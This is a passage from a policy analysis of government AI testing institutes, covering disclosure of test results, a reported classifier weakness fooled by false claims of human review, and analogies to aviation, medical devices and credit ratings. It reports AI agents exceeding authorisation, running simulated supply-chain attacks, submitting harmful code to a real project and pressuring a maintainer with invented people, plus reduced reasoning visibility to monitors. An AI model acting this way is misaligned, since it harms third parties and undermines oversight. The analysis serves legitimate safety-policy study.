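Secrecy about the rules also puts some developers at a disadvantage. The White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its August preview of the review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked for the framework to be published. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses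 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Has publication resumed?

Publication has resumed for some Chinese models, though only briefly. On 17 July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July.

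These assessments contain little that an American developer could use to judge a rival. The Kimi K3 text gives the leading American models' results mostly as averages. It reports that four closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but does not name the models.

The institute published its guidance on incidents and its draft on measuring uplift in the autumn, so the November report carried by ABC News that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. But on 24 November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest item under "News and Updates" on the institute's page. For American models, the pause still appears to be in force six months after it began and four months after the White House finished the framework.

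### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes the results of hacking tests on named American models, such as Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Astra. These reports usually appear around or after a model's release, which is too late to help its first customers but often in time for a rival's next release decision. A developer that reads them can see roughly how far ahead another company is.

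AISI discloses less about safeguards. Its Trends Report combines results from many systems, and AISI says it is not meant to compare particular models or developers. For example, the report does not name the two models whose biological safeguards differed so widely. Its finding that every tested system had weaknesses is a useful warning, but developers cannot learn from it what to repair.

### A weakness that two companies share

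Suppose testers find that developer A's classifier, like Anthropic's, can be fooled by a false claim of human review, and developer B's similar classifier has the same flaw.

Suppose also that an attacker has a 1% chance each day of discovering the flaw at B unaided. B would find it in its own testing after 90 days, but could repair it within 10 days of a warning. If the testers published the method immediately, the daily chance of an attacker using it against B would rise to 30%. With a daily chance of p and T days until the repair, the chance that an attacker gets there first is

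1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

The average number of days for which attackers can use the flaw, counting zero when they never find it, is

T − [1 − (1 − p)ᵀ] ÷ p.

| What the testers do | Days until B repairs the flaw | Chance that attackers find it first | Average days of use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only A | 90 | 60% | 30 |
| Tell A and B privately | 10 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Publish the method at once | 10 | 97% | 7 |

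The private warning is clearly best. Choosing between silence and immediate publication is harder. Publication makes an attack almost certain, which is worse if one success is enough, as when someone saves instructions for making a pathogen. Silence gives attackers more than four times as many days of use, which is worse if the damage builds up daily, as it might with fraud.

Publication would be better than silence on both measures if B could repair the flaw in less than about two and a half days. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, within that limit, but Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards presumably took longer. Immediate publication would also be hard to justify for an obscure flaw. If attackers had only a 0.1% chance of finding it each day, they would have about a 9% chance of finding it during 90 days of silence.

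Private warnings can leak. If one in ten leaked immediately, the chance of an attack before the repair would rise from 10% to 18%. Staying silent would be safer than sending warnings only if more than half of them leaked.

B may not have the same flaw, in which case it would lose only the time spent checking after a warning. There is some evidence that weaknesses carry over between companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to create strings of text that also got past the safeguards of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although success rates varied widely. Safeguards have changed a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's attacks would carry over.

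### Reasons for keeping results private

Some findings would help attackers if published, such as a working jailbreak or a list of the biological questions a model answers well. UK AISI kept its biology results private in both 2024 exercises. Criminals could use even a ranking of safeguards to choose which product to try first. This reason for secrecy is weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards anyway.

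Test results can also reveal trade secrets. A score for an unreleased model, for example, would show competitors what a company was about to sell. This reason for secrecy is much weaker once the model is on the market and competitors can test it themselves.

Testers also worry about tasks leaking, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why they want to keep some private. DeepSeek presented the model in its own report as competitive with the American frontier, but the model did worse on several tests that the report had not included, one of them a software engineering test that CAISI had kept private. DeepSeek may have reported only its best results, so this does not prove that the model was trained on the answers to the public tests. Testers can guard against leaks by keeping the tasks private and still publish the scores.

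The most practical worry is that developers will stop submitting models if bad results become public. So far the evidence is mildly reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their American agreements after detailed reports were published in 2024, and both still give models to UK AISI, which publishes scores under their names. But most of those scores measure capability, and a high hacking score can help promote a model. A report that one company's safeguards were the weakest in the industry would be a harder test of whether that company would keep submitting models.

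### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

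The accident helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details, alerts the people who can fix urgent hazards, and publishes the edited reports. The regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

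People have filed more than two million reports, so confidentiality and limited protection can persuade them to share bad news. The number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to estimate because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

American AI testing has no equivalent to the separation between NASA and the aviation regulator. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which was also formally responsible for the export controls on Anthropic's models. A company that reports a weakness to CAISI may reasonably wonder who else in the department will see the information.

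Other parts of the system would be hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name usually hides their identity because there are thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of a safeguard could easily identify its owner. A public description of a jailbreak can also make an attack more likely, whereas a public warning about a mountain does not make the mountain more dangerous. Aviation's method of alerting the people who can fix a hazard would therefore suit frontier AI better than its public database.

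### Private alerts, delayed reports and partial results

Companies already have a channel for private alerts. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These rivals have agreed in principle to warn one another, but there is little public evidence of how often they do it or what they fix as a result. A government finding would enter the channel only if the tested company chose to pass it on, and developers outside the forum would not receive it.

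An institute could send the alerts itself without naming the company whose model had the flaw. It would need the tested developer's consent, preferably given in the general agreement before anyone knew whose model would fail. Small and open-source developers should get the alerts too, although sending them to more developers makes leaks more likely. An American agency would probably not send a working attack to a Chinese company, even if that company's models had the same flaw.

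Delayed reports work well for flaws that companies can repair. In ordinary software, Google's Project Zero team normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, which also puts pressure on slow companies. Anthropic's account of the false claim about human review was in effect a delayed report, since it appeared after the repair, and one sentence of it contained enough detail for a rival's engineers to check their own classifier. But Anthropic decided when to publish it and what to include. A testing institute could remove that choice by setting a deadline, but some developers might refuse the terms.

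Publishing results without methods works well for capability tests, because a rival can use a score on The Last Ones without knowing the network's passwords. But it works badly for safeguard tests, because a company that learns only that someone broke another company's classifier doesn't know where to look for flaws in its own. The White House could make its review rules less opaque by also publishing what developers need while keeping the test details secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will want to review their model.

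## Government testing as a reason for less scrutiny elsewhere

When an institute keeps its results private, outsiders may know only that it tested a model, but that alone could lead them to scrutinize the model less. Customers and journalists might ask fewer questions, and legislators might see less need for rules. Courts or insurers might treat the test as proof that the developer took care. Developers might do less testing of their own.

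Some relaxation would not make testing harmful overall. Suppose that everyone except the government would together catch 40% of a model's serious flaws in time, and that this falls to 20% once they hear about a government test. If the test independently catches half the flaws, the share that everybody misses still falls, from 60% to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Let s be the share that others catch without the test and s′ the share they catch with it. The test does net harm only if it catches less than

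(s − s′) ÷ (1 − s′)

of the flaws, which is 25% in this example. The danger is greatest in areas the institutes do not examine. A hacking test catches none of the flaws in how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager, so any relaxation there is a pure loss.

### What the institutes disclaim and what companies cite

US AISI and UK AISI warned in both of their 2024 reports against treating the results as a sign of safety. The companies mentioned the tests more briefly. The introduction to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, states in one sentence that the two institutes tested the model before release, without mentioning what they found. The institutes published their report, which included unflattering safeguard results, four weeks later.

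OpenAI (2024) used nearly the same sentence in the system card for o1, the safety document it published with the model, including the opening words "As part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". OpenAI was candid that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". But a reader on launch day learned only that two governments had examined o1, not that the version they tested had trouble using tools.

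OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) disclosed much more. It included separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and of how easily people can monitor it. UK AISI's results suggested that the length of task the model could complete without writing out its reasoning might have grown about tenfold, which would leave human and automated monitors less to read. OpenAI released Astra anyway. It based its confidence on its own alignment tests, in which Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions.

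In the same month, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it had run most of the tests itself and that outside evaluators contributed to its launch decisions. Citing the Financial Times, Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release because Anthropic declined to provide it.

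No company in these passages presents a government test as official approval. Readers who take it that way are probably filling in what the companies left out.

### Comfort without knowledge

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that a check can reassure people while giving them little information. Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, and when a scandal exposed a failed audit, the usual response was more auditing. Auditors could seldom judge the work directly, so they often checked whether an organisation had procedures for checking its own work. An organisation could pass because its paperwork was in order, and outsiders then had a reason to stop asking questions.

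AI institutes avoid part of this problem because they test models directly. UK AISI's staff try to break safeguards themselves, whereas the kind of auditor Power described might only confirm that the company had a department for doing so. His argument applies better to the public. People who heard that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, most of them unpublished, were reassured but learned almost nothing from it.

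Power interpreted a change in British public life but did not measure how much less people check after an audit. There also seems to be little direct evidence that government testing has reduced other scrutiny of AI. Researchers could test for this effect by showing business customers the same product description with and without a line about government testing, then comparing how many ask for further evidence before buying.

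### Testing agreements as a substitute for state law

OpenAI's lobbying is the clearest sign of pressure on legislators. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the federal government access and knowledge in return for relief from state AI bills. That August it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

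OpenAI already had such an agreement with CAISI, so it could have satisfied an enforceable state duty with an agreement that was not legally binding. American financial regulators made a comparable substitution when they wrote private credit ratings into their own rules.

California did not accept the proposal. Its frontier AI law lets state officials accept a federal standard for reporting serious incidents in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is about as strict, but a testing agreement does not exempt a developer from the rest of the law. California and New York both passed their laws while OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the US institute, so voluntary testing had not convinced their legislators that rules were unnecessary.

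Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 each contain half of the exchange that OpenAI wanted. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documents about its model but would not need a government test. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, without protecting them from lawsuits in return. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. A law that combined compulsory testing with legal protection could have much larger effects, as the history of medical devices shows.

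### When federal review of a medical device blocks a lawsuit

A 1976 law bars American states from imposing a safety requirement on a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. Manufacturers argue that a damages award amounts to such a requirement, because it penalises them for not designing the device differently. The Supreme Court has ruled differently on this depending on how the FDA reviewed the device.

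Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and she blamed the wire connecting it to her heart. The FDA had cleared the wire through a lighter review, limited to whether it was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. That review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval. The agency had told Medtronic not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the wire's safety. The Supreme Court allowed Lohr's claims to proceed, unanimously on the wire's design and by 5 to 4 on its manufacture and labelling. The FDA had never required this design, so a state court that found fault with it would not contradict any federal requirement.

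*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. This device had full approval, which meant that the FDA had weighed its benefits against its risks and that Medtronic could not make changes that affected safety without permission. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the approval imposed binding federal requirements on this specific device, so the 1976 law blocked the Riegels' claims. Patients can still sue when a manufacturer has broken the federal requirements.

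Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to compensation.

| | Full device approval | Lighter device clearance | Voluntary AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required before sale | Yes | Yes | No |
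| Main question | Is the device safe and effective? | Is it equivalent to a device already on sale? | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? |
| Binding terms for the specific product | Yes | Few | None |
| Effect on lawsuits | Blocks many state claims | Leaves most state claims open | No statute blocks claims because of a test |

Voluntary AI testing gives a developer less protection than even the FDA's lighter clearance. Congress has passed no law that displaces state claims against developers whose models a government has tested, and an institute's findings do not require a developer to build its model in any particular way. The institutes' comparisons with reference models resemble the equivalence review in Lohr, and their disclaimers resemble the FDA's letter to Medtronic.

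A developer could still tell a jury that it had submitted its model for testing. American courts generally accept compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof, and taking part in a voluntary test would presumably count for less. But if the institute had warned of the weakness that caused the harm, the plaintiff could use the warning to show that the developer knew about it. This gives developers a reason to fix the weaknesses testers find, but also to avoid asking for a test.

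Insurers do not appear to have become much less cautious about AI since government testing began. In November 2025, more than a year later, the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers were seeking regulators' permission to exclude AI-related losses from corporate policies. However, many of those policies cover businesses that use AI, and a test of the underlying model provides little information about how a business will use it.

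### Developers' own testing

In 2026, Anthropic reduced its biological-risk testing for one model, but it gave a reason other than government testing. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, reports that the company used only automated tests for these risks because the model was less capable than ones it had already assessed. Anthropic skipped sessions in which experts try to draw out dangerous help, as well as trials of how much the model helps people. For the more powerful Mythos 5.1, it again included biological and chemical tests run by people.

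OpenAI has continued to use private evaluators alongside government ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biological risk assessment that began 22 days before the model's release. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

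Two companies with government testing agreements still run or commission many other tests, but these cases don't show whether the companies would have done more without the agreements. Comparing spending and staff time on each type of test before and after the agreements began would provide better evidence.

### How critics use official findings

Published government findings can also increase scrutiny by giving outsiders evidence about models they could not have tested themselves. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model had created fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects. A journalist would have needed access to the model and a suitable simulation to produce the 29.2% figure.

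Ticong used an earlier AISI finding to question Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing. In hacking tests with internet access, AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and all but two involved the previous model, Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and used invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. Ticong asked why Mythos 5.1 was different, and the missing test was news only because earlier tests had led people to expect one.

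Independent reviewers also examine what companies report about their tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long critiques of system cards, titled one section "Misaligned! (As Found By UK AISI)". He also expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so the government's testing of the model hardly reassured him. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are.

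Officials have used the findings too. After AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". In the United States, Senator Budd drew on CAISI's DeepSeek reports in his letter defending publication.

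Readers can also be too alarmed by a test. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI cautions that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in public use. A reader who sees only a headline about the results could overestimate what an ordinary customer can do with the models.

Nearly all of these examples depend on UK AISI's willingness to publish. The American institute currently publishes almost nothing that critics can use about its tests of American models, while the companies can still say that the tests took place. The risk of false comfort is therefore greater in the United States than in Britain.

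## Credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors bought mortgage securities because rating agencies had judged them safe, and did little checking of their own. The chief executive of Citigroup told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, that $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Three agencies dominated the business, and all three misjudged the same securities at the same time.

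A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The main agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Their scales start at triple-A, the safest grade, and go down in about 20 steps called notches. Agencies used to sell ratings to investors, but since the 1970s they have mostly charged the company or bank that sells the debt, called the issuer.

### How risky loans became triple-A securities

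Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments, divided into layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after the losses have used up every tranche below it.

Take a pool of two $100 loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The bank sells two tranches of $100 each. The lower one fails if either loan defaults, and the top one fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the top tranche fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the loans always default together, it fails 10% of the time. For a correlation of ρ between the defaults, the chance is

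0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between defaults | Lower tranche fails | Top tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The expected loss on the whole pool is $20 in every row. A higher correlation only moves risk from the lower tranche to the top one. An agency could therefore estimate each loan's risk perfectly and still misjudge the top tranche's risk by a factor of ten.

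The assumption matters more in larger pools. With 1,000 such loans and independent defaults, the share that default has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point around the average of 10%, so a top tranche that loses money only when more than 20% default looks almost perfectly safe. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 9.5 points, and a 20% default rate is only about one standard deviation above the average.

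Banks then bought lower tranches, often rated BBB, from many mortgage pools and combined them into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The agencies again rated most of each CDO triple-A. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* explains that the agencies believed that if one underlying security failed, a second was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

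A second layer of pooling multiplies any mistake in the first. If a CDO pooled the top tranches of two such two-loan pools, its own top tranche would fail 0.01% of the time with independent defaults, but 10% of the time if all four loans defaulted together. Wrongly assuming independence would then understate the risk by a factor of 1,000, compared with 10 for a single pool. Real CDOs were also poorly diversified. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007 and found that on average about 70% of the holdings were securities backed by home loans. About 75% of the holdings dated from 2005 and 2006, so a fall in house prices would hit most of them together.

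### The downgrades

From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Only six private-sector American companies had that rating in early 2010. In 2006 alone, Moody's rated 9,029 mortgage securities worth $869 billion triple-A and later downgraded 83% of them, according to figures from the commission's June 2010 hearing in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*.

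Benmelech and Dlugosz counted Moody's downgrades of structured finance securities, which include mortgage securities, CDOs and other securities made from pools of debt. There were 986 downgrades in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008. The average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 notches. Moody's ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better in the 2001–02 recession. Moody's downgraded about 30% of those bonds in 2002, but by only 1.8 notches on average.

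Benmelech and Dlugosz probably far understate the share of structured securities downgraded in 2008. They report 6.7%, based on a total of 442,908 securities, but write elsewhere that 111,988 were outstanding that January. Dividing by the smaller number gives about 26%.

A downgrade is a change of opinion and does not necessarily mean that investors lose money. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises a study by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who followed private mortgage securities until the end of 2013. Total losses were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, and triple-A securities backed by subprime loans did comparatively well. But the worst failures were among the CDOs built from mortgage securities, which the study does not cover. By February 2009, financial institutions had written down the value of these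 CDOs by $218 billion, which was 42% of all their write-downs from the crisis. Some of that reflected market panic, but the concentration of write-downs in CDOs fits the arithmetic of a second layer of securitisation.

### A modelling error that the agencies shared

In its model for CDOs of corporate debt, S&P assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Analysts at Wachovia, a bank, called this assumption "outdated and implausible" in 2005. Two credit risk specialists had warned in 2003 that models of this kind did not account for recessions hitting many borrowers together.

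Moody's chief executive defended the ratings in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, telling senators that the 2006 loans had at first performed much like subprime loans in the 2000 and 2001 recessions, and that the economy then deteriorated in an "unprecedented and unanticipated way". This may be true, but a top tranche is at risk mainly in rare conditions that hurt most borrowers at once, so a triple-A rating has to allow for those conditions.

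Having several agencies did little to expose the mistake. When S&P and Fitch both rated a security in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, they gave it the same initial rating 81% of the time. The other two pairs of agencies agreed about 70% of the time, and most of the differences were small. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the commission that the stability and consistency of the ratings had lulled him and other investors into a sense of comfort.

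The table covers the securities that the 534 CDOs held, with downgrades up to January 2008.

| Number of agencies | Securities | Downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,858 | 12.8% |
| Two | 17,927 | 16.2% |
| Three | 8,187 | 21.8% |

Of the 4,938 downgraded securities, 4,700 (95%) had ratings from two or three agencies. Securities with more ratings were downgraded more often, but the additional ratings did not cause this. Many of the securities with only one rating dated from 2004 and 2005, before the worst loans were made, and issuers may have sought more ratings for complicated securities.

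The models also influenced what banks built. Moody's early CDO model rewarded diversity, which led managers to buy securities outside their usual sectors. Issuers designed new securities to do well under the current model, so any flaw in it could affect many securities.

### Payment by issuers

The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. An agency that refused a triple-A rating could lose the fee to a competitor.

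Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro analysed this conflict in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, an agency can give a bad security a good rating to earn a fee, but it risks its reputation, and with it future profits, if the security fails. In simplified form, inflating the rating pays if

fee > chance of exposure × value of the agency's reputation.

Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors take ratings at face value, and during booms, when fees are high and few securities fail. Two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because issuers can play them off against each other.

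Payment by issuers cannot fully explain why the ratings of mortgage securities failed, because companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better. The conflict of interest was probably stronger for mortgage securities, where a few large banks brought the agencies much of their repeat business. These securities were also harder to judge, which left more room for generous assumptions.

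### Issuers' choice among agencies

Issuers can cause ratings inflation even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assume that each agency's rating is right on average but contains random error. The issuer sees several ratings and publishes only the best, and investors fail to allow for this. If three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one notch, the highest rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. With five agencies, it will be about 1.16 notches too high.

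This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since the most favourable of several estimates decides the outcome. The bias is small for simple securities, on which honest agencies hardly disagree, and larger for complex ones.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence of this kind of shopping. Securities with only one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, after adjusting for the type and age of the securities. Those rated only by S&P did worst. But only about 6% of the sample had a single rating.

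The size of the disagreements also suggests that ratings shopping had a minor effect. The gap between S&P's and Moody's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.88 notches. If their errors were independent, each agency's error would have a standard deviation of about 0.62 notches, and publishing the best of three such ratings would add only about half a notch. The average downgrade in 2008 was more than ten times that. This calculation leaves out pressure that made all the agencies more lenient. An issuer's threat to drop one agency might have softened the others' standards too, without making their ratings differ.

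### Rules that required ratings

American regulators based capital requirements for banks, insurers and brokers partly on the ratings of their investments. Pension funds and money market funds also faced limits, based on ratings, on what they could buy. A fund that could not buy risky corporate loans directly could buy a triple-A security made from the same loans.

Marcus Opp, Christian Opp and Milton Harris modeled the effect of such rules in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). The investors in their model understand exactly how the agency behaves, but they will still pay extra for a high rating if it lets them hold less capital. When this advantage is large enough, the agency stops paying to find out which securities are good and just sells high ratings. Smaller advantages can make ratings either more or less informative.

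The rules explain the demand for high ratings better than they explain why so many securities were rated triple-A. Money market funds, for example, could also hold double-A securities, yet banks typically structured deals so that 70% to 85% of the securities were triple-A. Investors may simply have treated triple-A securities as riskless.

Regulators also came to rely on the ratings. According to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the inquiry that many regulators, including her own agency, had wrongly assumed triple-A securities would remain easy to sell.

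### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations and find other ways to judge credit risk. Bank regulators replaced ratings with formulas for securities made from pools of loans, and required banks to do more of their own analysis of other bonds. The Act mostly left in place the system in which issuers pay for their own ratings (Insurance Journal, 2011). State insurance regulators, whom the Act did not cover, still use ratings for many bonds.

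Insurance provides the clearest evidence of what can happen when regulators replace ratings. In 2009, state regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities and hired an outside firm to estimate losses instead. The regulators paid for the new assessments, which removed the conflict of interest with issuers. But they also loosened the rule for turning assessments into capital requirements, so the change did not make the system more cautious. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp estimated in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013) that by 2012 insurers had to hold less than $4 billion against these securities, compared with about $19 billion under the old system. In *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2022), written with Farzad Saidi, they found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded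 investments.

In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that after the Act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The Act also increased the agencies' legal exposure, so the study does not isolate the effect of removing ratings from regulations.

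### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

The modelling error is the closest parallel, because AI institutes and developers share some tests and methods and so can make the same mistakes. A developer could also repeat the tranche error by assuming that its safeguards fail independently. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, such as refusal training, an output filter and monitoring, would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same attacks.

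AI testers can attack the complete product to see whether it fails, but the rating agencies could not stage a national fall in house prices to see which securities survived. Users also expose an underestimated capability soon after a release, whereas the ratings looked sound for years while house prices rose. A judgement that a model will not contribute to a rare catastrophe is more like a rating, because several years without a catastrophe would do little to confirm it.

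The two cases differ most in who pays. Developers do not pay the American and British institutes, so testers do not lose revenue when they report a bad result. But the institutes depend on developers for access, as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 showed, and there are even fewer frontier developers than there were large banks arranging CDOs. Fear of losing access could make testers more accommodating, though UK AISI has continued to publish unflattering findings about the companies it depends on.

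Developers also have some room to shop, since they can commission private evaluators, decide which governments receive a model, and choose which findings to mention in a system card. Having several evaluators limits this only if developers cannot hide the less favourable results. Hiding them is harder when an evaluator publishes its own findings, as UK AISI does and the American institute does not.

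No rule yet makes investors or customers rely on a government AI test. Unlike a triple-A rating, the label "covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409 marks a model as potentially dangerous and brings extra government attention, so a developer might prefer to fall below the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California was closer to the old use of ratings. Under a rule like that, companies would value a testing agreement even if the tests produced no useful information.

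The institutes' disclaimers would offer limited protection if that happened. Regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules even though the rating agencies had long insisted that the ratings were only opinions.

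## Political control of the testing body

The government that pays for AI tests can replace the head of the testing body, change its remit or cut off its access to models. The issuers who paid for credit ratings had no such power over the rating agencies. When several developers rely on the same test findings, a single government decision of this kind affects all of them.

### Changes at the US institute

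| Date | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames US AISI as CAISI and changes its mission | Official announcement |
| April 2026 | CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, loses the job after four days | Well documented, but the reasons come from press reports |
| About April 2026 | The commerce secretary invites two White House officials to help manage CAISI | One unnamed Commerce Department official |
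| July 2026 | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns after three months | Public record |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to bring in three of the institute's senior officials | One unnamed White House official |
| November 2026 | News emerges that staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Announcing the 2025 change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed in the name of national security. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to help guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The voluntary agreements and much of the testing continued.

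Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, partly because of the administration's hostility to the company. The administration was not applying a general rule against hiring from the companies being tested, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, remained the institute's head of AI safety. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because a company's rivals may doubt results from a tester who used to work there. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head after Fall resigned. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

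Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by The Information on a plan to move three officials. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier.

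The Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News, may describe a later stage of the same change. It does not identify the White House office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two reports make it likely that control was moving towards the White House, but no published order confirms this.

### The case for closer ties

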